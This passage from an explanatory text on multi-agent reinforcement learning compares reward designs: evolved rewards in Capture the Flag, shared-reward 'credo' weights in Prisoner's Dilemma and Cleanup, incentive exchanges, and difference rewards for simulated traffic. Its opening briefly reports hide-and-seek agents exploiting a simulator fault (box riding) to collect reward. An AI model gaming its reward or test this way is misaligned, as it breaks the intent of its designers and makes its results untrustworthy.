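The penalty of 10 fixes one of these exploits, but box riding stayed in the game and became the fifth stage. Agents earn the same outcome reward whether they succeed through a clever plan or a fault in the simulator. In a contest, the fault can also shape what the opponents learn. The hiders learned to lock every box to defend against box riding, which would be impossible with real boxes.

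### Capture the Flag: learning inside selection

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to its own. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at home. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play this game two against two on randomly generated maps. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screen and could not send each other messages.

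An agent makes about 4,500 decisions in a match, so a single reward for the result gives it very little guidance. Quake III Arena, the video game the experiment is based on, awards points for certain events during the match. Jaderberg and colleagues used these points as the reward for their comparison agents. For their main agents, FTW ("For The Win"), they gave the events random starting weights and fixed only whether each event counted for or against the agent.

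| Event | Quake points | Initial sign for FTW agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Its teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent picks up or returns a flag, or tags another opponent | 1 | + |
| Its teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent | 0 | − |
| The opponents pick up, return or capture a flag | 0 | − |

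The Quake points don't penalize an agent when the opponents score, a weakness they share with a footballer's bonus for every team goal. The FTW agents' rewards cover the individual, team and match levels because they count the agent's own actions, its teammate's actions, and the opponents' successes.

Training combined two loops. In the inner loop, each agent *p* learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own expected discounted reward,

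w_p(event at step 0) + γ w_p(event at step 1) + γ² w_p(event at step 2) + …,

where w_p is that agent's table of weights for the 13 possible events. The outer loop searched for the weights that gave the agent's team the best chance of winning.

The outer loop periodically compared two agents from a population of 30, estimating how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. If the stronger agent was far enough ahead, the program copied its network and weights to the weaker one. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 games before the next change. The threshold was apparently a 70% chance of winning, although the published wording could also mean that an agent expected to win 69% of matches would be replaced.

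Separating the loops prevents agents from inflating their own rewards. If an agent could adjust its reward weights to collect more reward, it could assign a huge value to something easy, such as picking up the flag. The outer loop keeps such weights only if the agents that have them win.

### How the rewards and behaviour changed

Early in training, the FTW agents had a large reward weight for picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The agents defended their home base more often towards the end of training, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

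To find out what the agents were doing, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded matches into two-second pieces and had a program sort these into 32 groups of similar behaviour. In one group, agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which let them take it again as soon as a teammate had delivered it. In another, agents followed a teammate. This behaviour became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account, attributes the decline to agents learning to cooperate in more complementary ways. An escort is of little use if its teammate would be safe alone and it could be fetching another flag.

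Agents learned to wait in the opponents' base only if one part of their network updated at every step and another part updated only every few steps. Agents with a simpler network also had evolved rewards but didn't learn this tactic, so the rewards alone did not produce it.

### How much did the evolved rewards contribute?

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full agent, FTW, with several reduced versions. An agent that trained against itself with a reward only for winning or losing stayed close to random play. With Quake points, it improved but never reached the level of strong human players. The FTW agents passed that level after roughly 180,000 of their 450,000 training games.

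These agents differ in several ways at once. The effect of each change is easier to see in another test, "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had five minutes to collect as many flags as possible.

| Training | Network | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, against itself, Quake points | Simple | 9 |
| Contest, in a population, Quake points | Simple | 14 |
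| Contest, in a population, evolved rewards | Simple | 23 |
| Contest, in a population, evolved rewards | Two-speed | 37 |
| Fetch only | Simple | 30 |
| Fetch only | Two-speed | 44 |

Changing from Quake points to evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, but evolution may not account for all of the gain. The FTW agents' rewards also covered all 13 events from the start, including seven that have no value under Quake points. An agent with the same random weights but no evolution would show how much of the gain came from rewarding more events, but the study did not test one.

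Discounting, as well as sparse reward, may explain why the win-only agent failed. The published settings are a discount factor of 0.99 per decision and 15 decisions per second. If the win-only agent used them too, a win 30 seconds away was worth only about 1% of its full value, so the result could hardly influence what the agent learned from the first four and a half minutes of a match. OpenAI's win-only Dota 2 agents, which did learn, had a much longer horizon.

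### Playing with and against people

Forty people with experience of such games played in a tournament with randomly mixed teams. On average, pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than pairs of FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when teamed with an agent, and then only about 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents more collaborative than the humans. However, the players were not allowed to talk to each other, which removed one of the main advantages of a human team.

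Two professional game testers who could talk freely won 25% of their matches against a pair of agents after 12 hours of practice. On a single fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' preferred routes and staying off those routes. The agents had learned to play well on unfamiliar maps, but they did not adapt to opponents who had learned their habits.

The agents reacted faster than people and were more accurate, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48% for humans. To make the contest fairer, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games against these delayed agents, and the professional testers won 30%.

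Training in a population of 30 probably did much to help the agents play well with unfamiliar teammates. Each match combined agents of similar skill from that population, so an agent couldn't rely on one partner's habits. The racing drones that had trained in a fixed group of four lacked this variety.

### Scale, evolution or practice

In both experiments, agents had to learn which of their thousands of small actions affected the outcome they were rewarded for, but this was easier in hide-and-seek. Its agents receive a reward at every step after the preparation phase, so even an unskilled hider gets quick feedback on whether stepping behind a wall helped. The hard part was discovering long sequences of actions such as the box ride, and OpenAI used hundreds of millions of games to find them. The Dota 2 agents rewarded only for winning are a better example of using scale to overcome a sparse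 reward.

DeepMind's approach needed fewer games, but each was long, and 1,920 ran at once. People also had to list the events that might matter. The outer loop could change how much a tag was worth, but it could not add a reward for an unlisted event, such as guarding a corridor.

Two experiments with simulated football show the promise and limits of evolving rewards. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), agents at first mostly pursued frequent personal rewards, but selection by match results shifted the weight towards the result of the game. OpenAI had made a similar change by hand when it raised team spirit. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), however, researchers added rewards meant to encourage coordination, and the players did worse overall. On average, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The researchers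 suggest that the rewards conflicted, and that a population of 16 was too small to tune so many weights.

A more recent experiment used hand-written rewards first and then dropped them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to play volleyball three against three. The drones first practised seven skills, such as serving, passing and attacking, each with its own detailed rewards. Next, a separate network learned which drone should use which skill. Its reward depended on whether the team won the rally, with an additional term for touching the ball. Finally, the researchers trained the skills themselves on this team reward, minus a penalty for departing too far from what the drones had already learned. The penalty kept the drones from forgetting how to hit the ball while the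 new reward was still too rare to guide them.

Before the last stage, every team used three touches, with one drone passing, one setting the ball up and one attacking. Afterwards, the drone that was supposed to set the ball up sometimes sent it straight over the net, like the "dump" shot in human volleyball, even though this gave up the reward for a third touch. Its original reward had trained it to place the ball for a teammate, so only the team reward gave it a reason to surprise the opponents.

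Teams that had completed the last stage won 71.5% of rallies against teams that had not, with a spread of 8 points over three runs. They also won 82.9% on average against five other methods. The first comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new reward, because the last stage also gave the drones more training.

### What the opponent adds

With either network, agents trained only on fetch collected more flags in fetch than agents trained in the contest. Two agents can evidently learn to collect flags together without opponents, and they get slightly better at it if they don't also have to learn tagging and defence. But the contest-trained agents had never played fetch, and with the better network they still got 84% of the fetch-only agents' score. Fetch also gives agents no chance to learn how to protect their flag.

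Teammates don't need an opponent to divide up the work, either. Abmarl's *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, a demonstration from a simulation toolkit, describes agents that forage for resources on a grid. When they trained without opponents, they learned to spread out and cover the map. When they trained with a team of hunters, they also learned to scatter when chased, and the hunters sometimes boxed them in. The spreading out may not have been cooperation, because each forager was rewarded for what it collected itself, and a selfish forager also does better away from its neighbours. The demonstration includes videos and descriptions but no measurements.

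OpenAI compared its hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for curiosity, which received a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely been in. The curious agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose and did not build shelters. This shows that the contest led to more recognisable skills than curiosity did, but the two groups had entirely different goals. A closer test of competition would keep the hiders' reward the same and have them play against seekers that had stopped learning. The skills were also hard to transfer. The hide-and-seek agents did better than the others on many of a set of new tasks, but they didn't learn them dramatically faster.

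The cleanest comparison comes from drone racing, though between individuals, not teams. Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones either alone or against another drone, with the same sparse reward for passing gates and finishing laps. On tracks without obstacles, the drones trained alone took 11% and 13% longer per lap than drones rewarded for steady progress. This makes sense because a drone with no rival, like one whose opponent has crashed, gains little by flying faster. On the harder track with obstacles, the drone trained alone did not complete any of its 50 three-lap runs.

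The drones that had trained against a rival did learn to handle the obstacles, and they won 91% of their simulated races on average across all tracks and opponents. Adding a reward for overtaking to the reward for progress didn't help, and often made the drones worse. The advantage seems to come from combining an opponent with a reward that doesn't prescribe a method. It was smaller in some match-ups, such as on the easier track without obstacles, where the drones won only 62% of races against those that had trained alone with the same reward.

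What an agent learns also depends on which opponent it trained against. In races between real drones, Pasumarti and colleagues' best policy drew three times against a weak opponent that flew erratically, crashing in two of those races while clearly ahead. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of self-play, in which agents specialise in beating one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents to train against. Choosing from the pool at random wastes games on opponents that are much too weak or too strong, so newer methods select the more challenging ones more often.

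## Cleaning the river: mixing self, team and whole-group reward

In hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, one team could succeed only if the other failed. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied teams that have no rival to beat and can all do well at once. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three amounts:

reward = w_self × own reward + w_team × team average + w_all × population average.

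The weights add up to 1, and Radke and colleagues call them the agent's "credo". Unlike OpenAI's Dota 2 reward, a credo doesn't subtract what other teams earn, so an agent never gains just because another team does badly. In these experiments, all teams are the same size and all agents in a run have the same weights, so sharing moves reward between agents without changing the total. The average reward per agent therefore shows how well the whole population did under any credo.

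### Cooperating with outsiders

The first experiment uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit of reward so that its partner gains 5. Two cooperators get 4 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1.

Twenty-five agents form five teams of five. In each of a million episodes, the program pairs every agent with a partner, who is a teammate one time in five. The agent sees only which team its partner belongs to, so it can learn to treat teams differently but can't respond to an individual's past behaviour.

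Over five runs, agents that put all their weight on their own reward quickly learned to defect against everyone, while those that put it all on the population average learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents that put it all on the team average soon cooperated with teammates, which their reward favours, but nearly all of them also cooperated with outsiders, whose rewards didn't count towards theirs. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, reports that only one of these team-weighted agents across all the runs learned to defect against outsiders.

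Radke and colleagues had calculated that these team-rewarded agents would do better to defect. Their analysis covers a single round, in which an agent chooses before it knows whether its partner is a teammate. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average by (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and cooperating with an outsider loses 1. If one partner in five is a teammate, cooperating changes the expected reward by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. Cooperating would break even only if a third of partners were teammates.

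The agents in the experiment faced a slightly different problem. Their team average covers all five members, so cooperating adds 4/5 = 0.8 to it when the partner is a teammate and subtracts 1/5 = 0.2 when the partner is an outsider. If an agent couldn't tell the two apart, the gains and losses would cancel exactly, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. But the agents could tell them apart, and they didn't learn to avoid the 0.2 loss by defecting against outsiders.

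Radke and colleagues hypothesize that a habit of cooperating learned with teammates could carry over to outsiders, because each agent uses one network for both kinds of partner. Sharing makes rewards vary less, and games with teammates give a strong signal in favour of cooperating. Cooperating with outsiders lowers the agent's reward only slightly, and the loss is hard to detect, because that reward also depends on the games its four teammates are playing.

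An earlier experiment is consistent with such a spillover. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, gave 30 agents pure team reward and varied the benefit of cooperation. In five teams of six, agents cooperated with everyone when the benefit was 5. When it was 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. Helping an outsider lowered the team average by one sixth of a point in both cases, so this loss can't explain the difference. But helping a teammate raised the average by one sixth of a point at the lower benefit and four sixths at the higher, so any spillover should be stronger at the higher benefit. Individual rewards also vary more at the higher benefit, which makes the loss from helping outsiders harder to detect. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

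The effect held across team sizes. With a benefit of 5 or 10, the 30 agents earned about as much under every division into teams as under full sharing. However, the effect depended on the cost. In the 2023 experiments, agents that received only team reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations of cost and pairing probability.

Designers shouldn't rely on agents continuing to help outsiders. If the agents do so only because they haven't learned that it slightly reduces their reward, a better learning algorithm or longer training could end it.

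### A mistake in the published condition

Radke and colleagues also give a condition for when cooperation pays under any mixture of weights:

w_team × (ν − 2c/(b + c)) + w_all × (b − c)/2 ≥ w_self × c.

Here *b* is the benefit, *c* is the cost and ν (nu) is the probability that the partner is a teammate. The bracket after w_team is a pure number, while the other two terms are amounts of reward, so adding them makes no sense. The paper's appendix reveals the slip. Near the end of the derivation, it divides the team term by (b + c)/2 and leaves the other terms as they were. Without that division, the condition is

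w_team × (ν(b + c)/2 − c) + w_all × (b − c)/2 ≥ w_self × c.

The two versions agree when all the weight is on the team, so the mistake doesn't affect the −0.4 above. They can disagree when the weights are mixed. Suppose half of all partners are teammates, the benefit is 5, the cost is 1, and the weights are 0.2 for self and 0.8 for the team. The left side is 0.13 in the published version and 0.4 in the corrected one, and the right side is 0.2. Defection is therefore the better choice under the published version, and cooperation is better under the corrected one. Radke and colleagues mention this case as one where a little self-interest is enough to make defection the better choice.

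Even the corrected condition treats the two players as if they were the whole group. The same weight on a group average has less effect in a larger group, because each agent contributes less to the average. In a population of 25, cooperating raises the population average by only 4/25 = 0.16. An agent with weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the population therefore changes its reward by 0.8 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.07 when it cooperates, so it does better to defect against everyone. If the 0.8 is on the team instead, cooperating with a teammate raises the team average by 0.8 and the agent's reward by 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44, and only cooperating with outsiders lowers its reward. Consistent with this, at a cost of 1 and a self weight of 0.2, agents cooperated more when most of the remaining weight was on the team than when most of it was on the population.

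### Cleaners and pickers

Agents in Cleanup, the second test, have to work out who does what, whereas an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate by choosing one action. Cleanup is played on a grid with a river on one side and an apple orchard on the other. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks. Waste builds up in the river, and no apples grow while waste covers 40% or more of it. As the waste falls from 40% to zero, the chance of an apple appearing at each spot rises from 0 to 5% per step. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for it. A selfish agent would rather stay in the orchard while others clean, but if every agent does this, nobody gets any apples.

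Radke and colleagues put six agents in three pairs and tested all 21 combinations of weights in increments of 0.2, with eight runs of 160 million steps for each combination. Fully selfish agents did worst. The table shows four other combinations. Its middle columns, calculated from the reward formula, show how much reward an agent receives for one apple, depending on who picks it.

| Weights: self, team, all | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Average reward per agent | Typical roles |
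|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 | One cleans, one cleans part of the time, four pick |

Agents that shared everything earned the least of these four groups because too many of them cleaned. The river was clean, but only two agents picked apples, collecting a little over 700 each. With a self weight of 0.2, two cleaners were enough to supply four pickers, who collected about 600 each. With a self weight of 0.4 and the rest on the team, only one pair fully divided the work. In another pair, the agent that might have been the cleaner spent part of its time picking, and the dirtier river left the four main pickers with just over 400 apples each.

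The apple counts for each setting come from a single run that Radke and colleagues chose as typical, and they don't quite match the averages. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give the six agents an average of 400, well above 305.5, so other runs probably did worse.

Rewards can also be distributed differently even when the averages are similar. Using the counts from the typical runs, weights of 0.2 on an agent's own reward and 0.8 on the whole group's give each picker 440 and each cleaner 320. If the 0.8 goes on the team's reward instead, two pairs each have a cleaner, who gets 240, and a picker, who gets 360. Both members of the third pair pick apples and get 600 each, free-riding on the other two pairs. In the 2022 experiments, two teams of three did about as well as three pairs and shared the reward more equally. Each team of three can supply one of the two cleaners.

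### Why full sharing fell short

With full sharing, every agent receives the population average, so all six would have received more reward with two cleaners and four pickers. The agents had an incentive to adopt this arrangement but failed to learn it.

If two cleaners can supply four pickers, three can presumably supply three. One of the four cleaners could therefore have moved to the orchard alone and, if it picked 600 extra apples, raised everyone's reward by 100. So these agents don't seem to have been stuck in a bad equilibrium, unlike the two that settled on Z because neither could gain by switching alone.

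Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment is the obstacle. Under full sharing, a cleaner that enters the orchard and picks its first apple receives 0.17 for it, the same as for each of the roughly 1,400 apples that others pick during the episode. With weights of 0.2 for self and 0.8 for everyone, it receives 0.33 for its own apple and 0.13 for anyone else's, so its own success stands out more. Pickers also receive more reward than cleaners under these weights, which draws surplus cleaners to the orchard. The remaining cleaners still have a reason to clean because they receive a share of what four pickers collect.

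A designer could test this explanation by training agents with partial sharing until they settle into two cleaners and four pickers, then switching them to full sharing. If the agents kept their roles and earned as much reward as before, the problem would be finding that arrangement. If they drifted back towards four cleaners, the shared signal would also be too weak to maintain it.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the combination with 305.5 is the best of 21, and picking a winner afterwards tends to exaggerate its lead. The case for a high team weight is stronger, because the other four combinations in the top five all have a team weight of at least 0.6. According to Radke's thesis, agents in pairs and in teams of three with pure team reward each earned 33% more than agents under full sharing.

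Roles under full sharing also varied. In two of the eight runs in the 2022 experiments, three agents cleaned and three picked. Those agents did better than selfish ones but worse than agents in teams of two or three.

### Small teams and large ones

Sharing rewards helps agents learn to clean, even though it makes it harder to tell whose action earned the reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a world that has two places. Visiting the first earns nothing but switches on a reward that any agent can collect at the second. An agent on its own has to learn to alternate between the two, although the first visit brings no immediate reward. If a teammate is already waiting at the second place, the first visit is rewarded immediately, because the agent gets a share of what the teammate collects.

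This advantage fades as the team grows. A teammate is almost always collecting, so the agent receives much the same shared reward whatever it does and can no longer distinguish the switch from other locations.

The researchers tested this in a version with two extra places that do nothing. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward. A pair earned 66.5%, even though about a third of what happened was random. Adding more teammates helped little, and agents in larger teams visited the switch too often and the reward too rarely, much like the surplus cleaners in Cleanup. In a foraging game where agents had to maintain supplies of both food and water, a lone agent earned no reward and teams of two to four did best.

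In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best over ten runs. Teams of four split evenly into cleaners and pickers, and the two cleaners worked on different stretches of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch. But these experiments had only one team at a time, so a larger team also meant more agents in the world, and crowding could explain part of the decline in larger teams. The credo experiments are better evidence because the number of agents stayed at six and only how they shared reward changed.

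Radke and colleagues prove that the information an agent's reward carries about its own actions falls to zero as the size of the team approaches infinity. In a team of six, the signal is weaker but still present, and more data could in principle make up for the weakness, as in the simplified calculation for Dota 2. Another remedy is a difference reward, which subtracts what the group would have earned without the agent from what it actually earned. This sharpens the signal without making the agent selfish.

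### Letting agents choose their own weights

The best weights depend on the game, and a designer may not know them in advance. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) therefore let each agent adjust its own weights. A second learner inside the agent can change them in steps of 0.2 every 96 episodes, and it evaluates each change by the reward the agent then receives.

All six agents started Cleanup with full sharing and averaged 320 by the end of training, compared with 264 for agents that kept full sharing throughout. Agents with fixed team reward did better than both. In one run the paper describes in detail, three agents cleaned for the first half of training. One of them then switched to picking, after a period of putting more weight on itself and its teammate.

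These are preliminary results from four runs. The agents learned more gradually with a newer version of the training software, so Radke and Tilbury doubled the length of training. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Under full sharing, the agents now settled on three cleaners and three pickers instead of the usual four and two. The game and the reward hadn't changed, so this is further evidence that the shortfall depends on how the agents learn.

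However, the method gives pickers an incentive to stop sharing. Each agent puts part of its apples into shared pools and draws from each pool in proportion to the weight it has chosen. Suppose two pickers collect 700 apples each and all six agents share everything, so each receives 233. A picker that stopped sharing would keep all 700, at least until the cleaners changed their behaviour. Agents that choose their own weights therefore face a new form of the original dilemma. DeepMind avoided this problem in Capture the Flag because it judged reward weights by matches won. The Cleanup agents did keep sharing in these four runs, but with more training the pickers might learn to stop.

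### The least sharing that works

If sharing makes credit harder to assign, a designer would want to share no more than necessary. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* defines a game's self-interest level as the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can keep such that cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. Each agent divides the rest equally among the others. The level can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of agents, because keeping that fraction already gives everyone the group average. A level close to 1 means hardly any sharing is needed.

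How much of its reward an agent can keep and still benefit from cooperating depends on the number of agents and on who depends on whom. In one example, an agent gives up 1 to provide others with 3. With two agents, each can keep up to 3/4 of its reward. With three, the benefit of 3 is split equally between the other two. If everyone keeps a fraction *s* and shares the rest equally, a cooperating agent loses *s* and gets back 3 × (1 − s)/2, so it benefits only if *s* is below 3/5. If the agents instead stand in a circle and each one's help goes entirely to the next, each can give its shared reward to the one agent whose help it needs and keep up to 3/4, as in the two-agent game. Agents in Cleanup can't share with just one other agent in this way, because every picker depends on every cleaner.

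These calculations work for small games with a table of rewards. For longer games, Willis and colleagues estimated the level from experiments in Harvest and Clean Up. Their Clean Up results are close to those for credo. In the credo experiments, with six agents and weights of 0.2 for self and 0.8 for everyone, an agent's own apple is worth 2.5 times as much to it as another agent's. In Willis and colleagues' seven-agent game, total reward was highest when this ratio was 2 and about 10% lower when it was 2.5. The credo experiments tested no ratio between 1 and 2.5 or between 2.5 and 5, so the best weights for six agents may also give a ratio nearer 2.

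The two studies differ more on the harm from sharing too much reward, which was clear in the credo experiments but uncertain in those of Willis and colleagues. One likely reason is that the agents in the Willis experiments had learned to clean and pick alone before meeting other agents, while the credo agents had to discover cleaning, picking and a division of labour all at once. If full sharing mainly makes skills and roles hard to discover, it should do less harm to agents that already have the skills. The games also differ in their code and number of agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

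### Paying one another during the game

Schemes with fixed weights set the shares of reward before the game starts. In other schemes, agents pay one another as they play. The simplest is gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that sends reward to another agent. Radke and colleagues object that gifts can create reward that nobody earned in the game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* argues that payments during play are also harder to work out in practice, because an agent has to decide what to pay for every combination of actions in every situation, but only has to choose a fixed share once.

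Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that many incentive schemes also depend on the size of the game's rewards. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10. In another method, LIO, agents learn how large an incentive to give. They cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the original rewards but stopped when the researchers changed the rewards' scale.

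Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards to adjust those rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far minus the number it received. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own reward.

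Suppose an agent defects against a cooperator and gets 5, while the cooperator gets 0. The defector sends the number 5. If the cooperator's average is also 0, it replies with −5. This swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 5. With this exchange, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, even if the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, because the amounts exchanged grow with them.

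The penalty depends on the victim's average reward. If the pair usually cooperates, that average is close to 3, so the victim replies with −2 and the defector keeps about 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Repeated exploitation lowers the victim's average and increases the penalty. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents respond more to systematic exploitation than to a single unlucky result.

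DRIVE provably makes cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the reported experiments, it also sustained cooperation in longer games with changing rewards, where competing methods failed. The proof concerns incentives, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

It also assumes that agents follow the protocol. A defector that never sends its reward receives no replies and is not penalized, and a neighbour that understates its average receives more than it should. This is a minor concern if one designer controls all the agents and can build the exchange into their training. If the agents belong to different owners, someone has to enforce the transfers. Fixed sharing needs enforcement too. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* suggests legal contracts or "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions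 are met.

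## Road traffic: selfish, shared and corrected rewards for drivers

A reward based only on a driver's own travel time leaves out the delay the driver causes others. A shared reward based on the whole city's traffic includes that delay but, as in Cleanup, makes credit assignment harder. The difference reward, which is the system's score minus the score it would have without the driver, can avoid both problems.

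### What one more car adds

Suppose a road scores 1 point for each car up to five and loses 1 point for each additional car. With seven cars, the total is 5 − 2 = 3. If one driver stays at home, the total rises to 4.

| Reward | If the driver goes | If the driver stays at home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the road's total | 3/7, or 0.43 | 0 | Go |
| The system's total | 3 | 4 | Stay at home |
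| Difference reward | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | Stay at home |

With equal shares, drivers gain by joining as long as the total stays above zero, so nine cars join and the total falls to 1. With the difference reward, the fifth car gets 1 and a sixth would get −1, so only five cars join and the total is 5.

In general, driver *i*'s difference reward is

D_i = G(z) − G(z_−i),

where G is the system's score, *z* is what all the drivers do, and z_−i is the same situation without driver *i*. Nothing driver *i* does can affect the second term, so any change in its behaviour changes D_i and G by the same amount. The two rewards therefore create the same incentives.

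The difference reward's advantage is lower noise. If the city has 100 such roads, the total on the other 99 may vary by 20 points from day to day, so a driver that receives the system's total can hardly detect its own effect of 1 point. The difference reward cancels this variation because the other roads contribute the same amount with or without the driver.

### Choosing when to leave

*Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008) compared own, system and difference rewards in a simple model of a commute. Each of 1,000 drivers chose one of nine departure slots on a single road, and each slot had room for 250 cars. The middle slot counted 20 times as much towards the city's score as the first or last. Cars over the limit stayed on the road into the next slot. In the harsher of two versions, overcrowding also reduced the number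 of cars that could get through. Only 205 cars got through when a slot had 300, and about 90 when it had 500.

In this test, a driver's own reward was the score of the slot it chose. Tumer and colleagues found that, across all their experiments, drivers given the difference reward reached 93–96% of the best possible result. Drivers given the system's score reached 63–68%, hardly better than the 62–64% from choosing at random. Drivers given their own reward ranged from 48%, well below random, to 72%.

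In the departure-time model, drivers rewarded for their own slot improved for about 70 episodes and then got worse. At first they spread out at random, and the city's score rose as they discovered the valuable slots. But they kept moving into those slots after the slots were full, and they were still overcrowding the best ones when the experiment ended at episode 400. The jam at Arena's crossroads may have developed in a similar way.

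In a second test, all 1,000 drivers wanted to arrive in the middle slot, and each driver's own reward depended on how close it came. In the harsher version of the road, drivers with this reward reached 75–80% of the best possible total, while drivers with a difference reward, which also penalized them for delaying others, reached about 90%. The average driver therefore arrived closer to the desired time with the difference reward. In the milder version, where a jam doesn't reduce the number of cars that get through, drivers with their own rewards also did nearly as well as possible.

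An exact difference reward requires working out what would have happened without each driver. For the second test, Tumer and colleagues approximated it by starting with the driver's own score and subtracting the score of a car arriving in each slot the driver spent stuck on the road, as if the driver had kept one other car from getting out each time.

Tumer, Welch and Agogino also studied lane choice, where drivers pick among lanes of different capacities. In *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem* (2009), they report that rewards of this kind again did significantly better than purely individual or purely system-wide ones.

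Real drivers might ignore the advice of an agent trained this way, and Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their scheme prevents a driver from gaining by doing so. On the invented road, a sixth driver who cared only about an equal share would get 4/6, or 0.67, by joining the five already there.

### Yielding and queueing at close quarters

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to steer and accelerate continuously through five crowded scenes, rather than choose a departure time once per trip. Each car's own reward was for progress towards its destination, with a bonus or penalty at the end of its run. The run ended when the car arrived, crashed or left the road, and a new car then replaced it.

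Their method, CoPO, mixes this reward with the average reward of the cars within 10 metres:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × neighbours' average.

The angle φ sets how much a car's own reward counts relative to its neighbours' average. At 0° only its own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the neighbours' average counts. A negative angle would reward a car for its neighbours' failures. Each car draws its angle from a bell curve, and a second learning process shifts that curve to raise the average reward of all cars. DeepMind's outer loop for Capture the Flag similarly tuned rewards to improve a broader result.

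The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, averaged over eight training runs for the selfish and CoPO cars.

| Reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own only | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Neighbours' average only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| All cars' average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, angles fixed around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
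| Mixed, angles learned (CoPO) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

At the intersection, which had no traffic lights, selfish cars rushed into the middle, blocked it and often crashed, much as Song and colleagues described at Arena's junction. CoPO cars queued, gave way, and in some scenes reversed to make room. They also learned to overtake and cut in front of others, which sometimes caused a crash when the other car held its course.

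Peng and colleagues note that a crash would end a car's run, so even a selfish car has a reason to yield. The mixed reward adds a second reason by including the neighbours' rewards, which a crash would also lower.

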